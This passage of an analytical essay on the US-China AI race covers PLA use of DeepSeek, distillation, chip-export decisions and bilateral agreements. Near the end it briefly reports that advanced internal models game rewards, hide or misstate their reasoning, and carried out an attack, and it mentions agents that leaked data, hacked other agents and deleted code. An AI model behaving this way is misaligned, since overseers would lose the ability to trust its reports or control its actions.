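By 2025 many units were asking for particular models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe some of the requests:

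- A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and had functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- Another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, extract information from them and analyse flight paths.
- A third request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.
- A military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar it from buying, to run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with 70 and 32 billion parameters.

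The models in the last request are far smaller than the best Chinese ones, which suggests that the laboratory cared more about having a model on its own machines than about having the strongest one. A request also shows only what a unit wants, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot establish how widely the PLA uses AI.

Chinese military researchers also benefit from American models that they cannot openly buy. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This technique, called distillation, can help China build military software using American frontier advances, though turning a paper or patent into a working weapon takes much more work.

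### Does China have a structural advantage?

Kahl and Mitre write that China has a "structural advantage" in turning commercial technology into military capability, because the state requires civilian and military organisations to cooperate under a policy Beijing calls military-civil fusion. Beijing has used the term less in recent years, but QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion* argues that Beijing dropped only the name, which had become an irritant in relations with Washington.

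Ding reaches the opposite conclusion in a working paper, *The Best of Both Worlds?* He measured how far a country's military and commercial sectors share research and development, technology and know-how, infrastructure, and investment. He tested the measure on the Soviet Union before applying it to China, and found that China was well behind the United States in using the same technologies, facilities and people in both sectors. Chinese analysts also think China is behind, he writes, while Americans increasingly agree that it is ahead. Analysts in both countries have a reason to praise the other side's system, because a rival's success helps them argue for reform at home.

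The contract data partly support each view. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of the PLA's AI contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The PLA therefore buys from more than the old state arms makers. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer firms play a substantial role but still face barriers. They could not tell whether military-civil fusion was the cause.

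Ding is more convincing on how well the two systems work today, because he measures integration, whereas Kahl and Mitre infer it from a law and a policy. A government can order a company to cooperate without making it good at military work. But Kahl and Mitre may be right about AI in particular. The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without a close relationship with the company, by downloading them, putting them on a closed network and hiring a small contractor to adapt them. The Pentagon can do the same with open-weight models, but most of the best American models are closed, so it needs the developer's agreement to use them.

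The PLA and Zhipu may be forming closer ties. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two US House committees reported in November that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. This is weak evidence of a partnership, because the committees' report does not establish what they discussed and its sponsors want Congress to restrict Chinese models.

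### Which military uses reward a frontier lead?

The answer differs from one military task to another, and the earlier formula for a lead in use can show why. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B at the frontier but somewhat slower at changing its armed forces. The adoption lags in the table are invented.

| Use | What has to change | A's adoption lag | B's adoption lag | Who is ahead in use |
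|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in enemy software | A small team gets a new model | 1 month | 1 month | A, by 6 months |
| Intelligence analysis | The model needs secure networks and secret data, and analysts need to learn when to trust it | 18 months | 15 months | A, by 3 months |
| Logistics | Thousands of units have to keep usable records and follow new procedures | 48 months | 36 months | B, by 6 months |

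Cyber operations come closest to rewarding the inventor. Chinese open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind in cyber skills, and a spy agency with the leading model could find many software flaws in that time. It would still have to get into the right networks and stay there unnoticed, which can take longer than finding a flaw. Defence depends much more on adoption, because someone has to repair every vulnerable machine, so a frontier lead helps an attacker more than it helps a large military with old computers to protect.

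Decision support (software that helps officers choose targets or plans) falls in between. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the PLA had requested such systems for both strategic decisions and targeting. A small headquarters staff could start using one quickly. But the software would be little use if reports from the field arrived late or in formats it could not read, and fixing that would require changes across the whole force.

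For drones, producing more can matter more than having a better model. If country A makes 100,000 drones and half hit their targets, it gets 50,000 hits. If country B makes 200,000 with an older model and only 40 percent hit, it gets 80,000. Pilots, spare parts, radio links that survive jamming, and tactics matter too. China's strength in civilian drones could therefore be worth more than a lead of a few months at the AI frontier. PLA units have asked for drones from the consumer brand DJI, and *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) looks to the civilian industry for clues to future military designs.

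### What an unreliable system costs

Wide adoption helps only if the system works. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding traces all three accidents partly to software design flaws that went back years or decades. Contractors had often written the software with little advice from the people who would have to use it in a crisis.

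A system can be accurate in tests and still mislead its users if real threats are rare. Suppose an air-defence system examines 10,000 aircraft, ten of them hostile, and it detects 99 percent of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will raise about ten correct alarms and a hundred false ones. An operator who fires at every alarm will be wrong about nine times in ten, but one who learns to ignore the alarms will miss the real attack.

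Language models add a less visible kind of error. In June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). If a general expects the enemy to retreat, such a model may give too much weight to reports of a retreat. If every headquarters uses the same model, the mistake could spread through the whole army, whereas human staff officers might have disagreed with one another.

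The newspaper has also promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise can be kept. Keeping a human in charge gives some protection, but people can still misread what their equipment shows, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988.

Accidents also slow adoption, because soldiers who have seen a system kill their own side will switch it off when they can. The Pentagon's 30-day goal is reasonable for a model that summarises repair manuals, since a mechanic can check the answer against the manual. But a month is hardly enough to find out how a target-identification model fails. An army that tested it for another six months could end up with more units willing to use it.

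## What should a country do if it cannot tell which race it is in?

A government has to set its AI policy before anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible or how easily rivals could copy it. Some policies, such as building power lines, make sense in both kinds of race. On other issues, especially chips and model weights, the right policy for a frontier race is nearly the opposite of the right policy for a diffusion race.

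### Where the two races conflict

| Decision | If the frontier race matters most | If the diffusion race matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Keep them from rivals | Sell them widely, so that other countries build on them |
| Model weights | Guard them like military secrets | Publish safe models or license them cheaply |
| Education | Train and recruit top researchers | Teach millions of workers and managers to use AI |
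| Public money | Pay for giant training runs | Help small firms and public bodies adopt AI |

A rich country can afford to train both researchers and workers. If it costs $500,000 to train a researcher and $1,000 to put a worker through a short course, training 5,000 researchers and 5 million workers would cost $7.5 billion, about 1 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

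Frontier development and adoption also compete less for public money than they seem to, at least in the United States, because companies already pay for the giant training runs. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Washington doesn't own the leading laboratories or decide what they build, and that many of them are betting on superintelligence rather than broad diffusion. An extra $10 billion of public money would add little more than 1 percent to the four companies' spending, but it could fund grants of $10,000 each for a million small firms. Even an official who thinks the frontier matters more could therefore sensibly spend public money on adoption. A country without large AI companies faces a harder choice, because its government would have to pay for most of any frontier effort.

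Compromising on weights is harder. The United States could encourage its laboratories to publish models that are six months old and guard the newer ones. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, so the American ones would be slightly worse and might attract few users. Releasing newer models would attract more users but also help rivals more, and nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them.

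### Policies that help in both races

Sullivan and Feldman expect a few priorities to hold in most of their eight worlds: computing power, energy, basic research, talent, manufacturing and close work with allies. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six possible strategies and similarly look for "no-regret steps" that could form the basis of any of them.

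Electricity is the clearest example of an investment that helps in both races. A new power line can supply a laboratory that is training a model or a thousand offices that are using one, and if AI disappoints, it can still supply electric cars. Skilled people are nearly as flexible, since a good software engineer can work for a laboratory or a hospital. Security also helps in both races, because better defences make model weights harder to steal and make it safer for a bank to connect AI to its accounts.

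Even these policies can favour one race over the other. A government that builds power stations beside one enormous computing cluster has partly bet on the frontier race, because a service for ordinary users could run in many smaller data centres. Strengthening the whole grid would keep more options open, though it may take longer.

### How to choose when the policies conflict

For the harder decisions, Sullivan and Feldman recommend three steps:

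1. Choose a *base case*, the world that seems most likely, and ask whether each policy makes sense there.
2. Look at the worlds where the country has most to lose, particularly World One, and find ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes, even if those worlds are unlikely.
3. Hedge, by preferring policies that work in several worlds or that the government can reverse, and by avoiding those that would do serious damage if the base case is wrong.

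They also want the government to have a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would watch how fast the frontier is moving, how quickly others copy new capabilities and where China is investing, and would update the odds of each world accordingly.

The method doesn't include a way to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster. One way is to score each outcome and multiply the score by the outcome's probability. For example, the United States could use this to decide whether to let Chinese companies buy large numbers of advanced American chips. Suppose China is racing for the frontier, and there is a one-in-four chance that copying is hard, whether or not superintelligence is possible. The scores in the table compare selling with refusing to sell in the four remaining worlds, from the American point of view. Both the scores and the probabilities are invented.

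| World | Effect of selling | Score | Probability if superintelligence has a 10% chance | Probability if it has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: superintelligence, copying hard | China gets the scarcest ingredient in a contest that could be decisive | −20 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Three: superintelligence, copying easy | China catches up a little sooner, at a dangerous time | −4 | 7.5% | 30% |
| Five: no superintelligence, copying hard | Sales bring revenue but weaken a useful lead | −1 | 22.5% | 15% |
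| Seven: no superintelligence, copying easy | Sales bring revenue and keep customers on American technology | +3 | 67.5% | 45% |
| Expected score | | | +1 | −2 |

The United States should sell if the chance of superintelligence is 10 percent, but at 40 percent it should refuse because of the possible loss in World One. World Seven is the most likely world in both cases, so an official who looked only at that base case would sell in both.

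On these scores, selling and refusing are equally good if the chance of superintelligence is 20 percent. If the loss in World One were three times as large, that threshold would fall to 10 percent. If instead copying had an even chance of being hard, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent. Two officials could therefore agree about almost everything, including which world is most likely, and still disagree about selling chips because one puts the chance of superintelligence at 5 percent and the other at 25 percent.

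For chip sales, the relevant probability is that superintelligence arrives within the chips' useful life, which might be five years. Someone who is nearly certain of superintelligence by 2060 but doubts it will come before 2032 could still support selling today's chips, provided the revenue and the effect on Chinese chipmakers favour selling.

### The value of waiting

A government that refuses to sell chips this year can still sell them next year, but it cannot recall chips it has already sold. Suppose that by waiting a year, the government would learn whether superintelligence is within reach but lose a fifth of the gains from selling. With a 10 percent chance of superintelligence, selling now has an expected score of +1. Waiting scores about +1.4, because there is a 90 percent chance that superintelligence is out of reach, in which case the government sells a year later and gets four-fifths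 of an average gain of 2. Waiting is therefore better than selling now, even though selling now is better than never selling.

In practice, waiting is less valuable because a year would bring only partial evidence, and Chinese customers who moved to Huawei in the meantime might not come back. But the calculation explains why someone who doubts that superintelligence is near might still want to wait.

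Renting chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because Washington can order a cloud company to stop serving a customer. Yet in November 2026 Washington restricted renting abroad while still letting Chinese companies apply to buy H200s. One reason to restrict renting is that a laboratory can rent chips newer than the H200, train a model on them and keep the weights after the rental ends.

The decision may also matter less than the people arguing about it think. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been few orders, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese companies buy a tenth as many chips as Washington would allow, the gains and losses shrink to roughly a tenth.

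### What a diffusion strategy would involve

Jeffrey Ding turned his theory into advice for the American government in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for RAND. He thinks national security officials are preparing for a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" instead, and most of his paper describes a national strategy for it. His RAND colleague Jackson builds on a version of this idea in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). In that version, the marathon starts when the sprint ends, because a country that has built a very advanced system still has to put it to use.

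Ding's advice is useful even to someone who thinks AGI is close, because a country with well-trained engineers and adaptable firms would benefit from AGI sooner, whoever built it. The advice fails only if whoever builds AGI first can stop all other countries from adopting AI widely.

Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, thinks the contest is mainly social. In a June 2026 interview about his report *A New Age of Nations* (2026), he credited Britain's lead over France in the Industrial Revolution partly to private capital for new ventures. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms, including limits on child labour, that made industrial society more bearable.

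Mazarr draws on earlier RAND research that listed seven qualities of successful countries, including national ambition, opportunities for people from every part of society, and a habit of learning and adapting. AI could strengthen or weaken each of them. For example, the success of DeepSeek's models increased national pride in China, but people who let AI do their thinking may lose ambition. An adoption survey would count workers as users whether they learn more with AI or have stopped thinking for themselves.

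Most of what Mazarr recommends would happen outside Washington. He wants schools, firms, charities and local governments to teach people how AI works and to try different ways of using it. He also supports some government checks on models before release, partly so that people can see that someone is looking after their interests. He says the Chinese government has moved faster than America to order schools to teach AI literacy, but that nobody knows how far schools have complied.

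It is hard to budget for "national ambition", and the list of qualities relies on hindsight as much as Ding's history does. The timetable is also a problem, because Mazarr wants people to work out the main answers in a couple of years, while the British reforms he admires took decades. But he does identify an obstacle that extra engineers cannot remove, which is that people may refuse to use AI. When some Californian universities tried to make students use it, some refused, in some cases because of the electricity and water it consumes.

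The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats public trust as essential to using AI on a large scale. It suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment. Evidence on industrial robots is consistent with that, but evidence on cloud software suggests the opposite.

### Can adoption wait?

People who put the frontier first can reply that a country can always adopt AI later, but can't recover a lead once a rival is pulling away. If the United States neglects small firms for three years, those firms will lose some income but can then buy better models than they could have bought earlier. If the country loses the frontier in World One, it may never regain the lead.

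This is right about World One, so a government should guard against that world even if it is unlikely. But waiting is expensive in the other worlds. Suppose AI would eventually raise a country's output by 10 percent, with the gain building up evenly over twenty years. Starting two years late would cost a total of one fifth of a year's output, or $6 trillion for a $30 trillion economy. A country also can't train teachers, reorganise hospitals and rewrite regulations all at once when it starts.

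A country that falls behind in building the best systems can sometimes catch up, as Chinese laboratories have repeatedly done. Foreign markets can be harder to win back than a lead on a benchmark, for example if a government has signed a ten-year loan for a Chinese data centre.

The reply is most relevant where the two races need the same scarce resource. If chips were short, a laboratory might reasonably limit its customers' use of its systems for a few months to train its next model, but cancelling a course for nurses would not free up any chips.

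### The dangers of hurrying to the frontier

A laboratory that fears losing its lead has a reason to test less, and a government with the same fear has a reason to allow it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win. He argues that this belief rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security.

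Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that fast, a country that drops its safety rules gains a few months' lead and keeps the risks. This fits the evidence on copying, though in World One a few months might be enough to win.

He is less convincing on innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Such standards did help Tesla, which earned money by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. But a rule that creates demand for electric cars is very different from one that makes a laboratory delay a model, so the example is weak evidence of how AI safety rules would affect innovation.

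That loss may still be small. If American companies test each new model for two months before releasing it and Chinese companies don't, a six-month American lead in public models falls to four. Testing later models doesn't shorten the lead further, as long as the laboratories train the next model while they test the last one. To someone who thinks diffusion will decide the contest, fewer accidents are worth a single loss of two months.

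The argument about security is the most important, because it challenges the reason for racing. Abiri expects weaker rules to help hostile states spread propaganda in the near term, to make biological weapons easier to develop later, and finally to lead companies to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less safe. He concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play". But one country can't end the race alone, since its rivals might carry on. It can keep rules that barely slow it down, but rules that would slow it down a great deal probably need an agreement with its rivals.

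### The dangers of spreading AI fast

A diffusion race also gives companies reasons to take risks. Suppliers that want the world to use their models may publish the weights, which criminals can then download and users can strip of safeguards. Firms that fear falling behind may let agents act in systems that nobody has prepared for them. Jackson lists incidents in which agents leaked confidential information, hacked other agents inside a company and deleted a company's code.

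He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

Jackson expects such accidents to continue. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, in which serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so closely connected that there is little time to stop one failure from causing the next. Suppose a hospital's agent misreads a stock list and orders far too much of a drug. The supplier's agent accepts the order and cancels deliveries to other hospitals, whose agents then start buying from other suppliers. Each agent has followed its instructions, and the region could run short of the drug before anyone notices.

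Such accidents may be inevitable, but how often they happen can vary from country to country. Airlines run very complicated systems and have made flying much safer over the decades by investigating crashes and changing procedures. A country that did the same for AI would have fewer accidents than one that didn't.

Jackson therefore argues that countries should compete on *net benefit*, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI produces gains of 10 units a year in each of two countries. Country A starts first but loses 4 units a year to accidents, while country B starts two years later and loses 2. A's net benefit is 6 units a year and B's is 8, so B catches up with A's total eight years after A started and is 16 units ahead eight years later.

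The risk of accidents changes what counts as fast adoption. An agent that saves a company $1 million a year but has a 5 percent annual chance of causing a $30 million accident costs the company a net $500,000 a year on average. Testing it for six months would delay the savings but might still be worthwhile. A backup system or a manual override can also be worth buying, even if it makes the agent look less efficient.

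This argument has two limits. First, B can't fully protect itself by being careful, because an accident in A can also hurt B, for instance if A's agents disrupt a payment network that both countries use. Second, B needs eight years to catch up, and its careful adoption will not help if A reaches superintelligence during that time and uses it to dominate B. Jackson is mainly concerned with futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe, and his advice is strongest there.

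### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

So far, US companies have usually released their best models within months of building them, but that may be changing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, in which some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies and others wanted to stop training new ones.

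Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and stronger models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to look for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out, but according to the people Mills interviewed, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe.

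If the companies keep such models to themselves, the United States could have a large frontier lead but benefit very little from it in ordinary use. Suppose an American laboratory has a model a year ahead of anything in China, but its best public model is only level with the best Chinese open-weight one. An American factory choosing software would gain nothing from the lead. The laboratory would also have less revenue to fund its next model, though it would be safer from distillation.

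The companies could still share some of the benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone can read the proof. A laboratory could likewise use a secret model to design a drug or find software flaws and then publish the results. This works for problems whose answers other people can check and use, but less well for a firm that needs help with its accounts every day.

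Withholding a model slows diffusion but doesn't slow the frontier race. It could speed that race up if the laboratory does research on the chips it would have used to serve customers. A model can also do harm before its release. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Delaying training does slow the frontier race, and Anthropic said it had done this with a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, which would mainly affect diffusion.

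### What did Trump and Xi agree?

A country that slows down alone may lose ground, so a lot depends on whether the United States and China can slow down together. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments took some first steps by announcing regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House called AI "SI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to report.

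Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI launch major operations by itself.

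| Agreement | Could it slow the frontier race? | Could it slow the diffusion race? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting serious incidents | No | Hardly, though it could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis |
| Exchange of testing methods | No, unless a bad result stops further training | A little, if companies test for longer before release |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | No | Yes, for some autonomous weapons |
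| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown | Unknown |

The military agreement is the most specific, but armed forces could still use AI for logistics, translation and intelligence without breaking it. Its effect also depends largely on what counts as a "major" operation, and on whether a person who has ten seconds to approve a strike is really involved in the decision.

Exchanging test methods could even speed up diffusion, since hospitals and banks will adopt AI more readily if they trust the tests. But if laboratories in both countries don't release their strongest models, an agreement on tests before release will miss the systems that matter most to a frontier race.

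To slow that race, the two countries would have to limit training itself and find a way to check on each other, for example by letting inspectors see how large data centres use their chips. Sullivan and Feldman are slightly more hopeful about such a deal in World Three than in World One, because easy copying gives both governments reason to fear that terrorists and rogue states will get superintelligence too. The deal might therefore be hardest to reach in World One, where a frontier race is most decisive.

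Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither has publicly offered to limit training. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.
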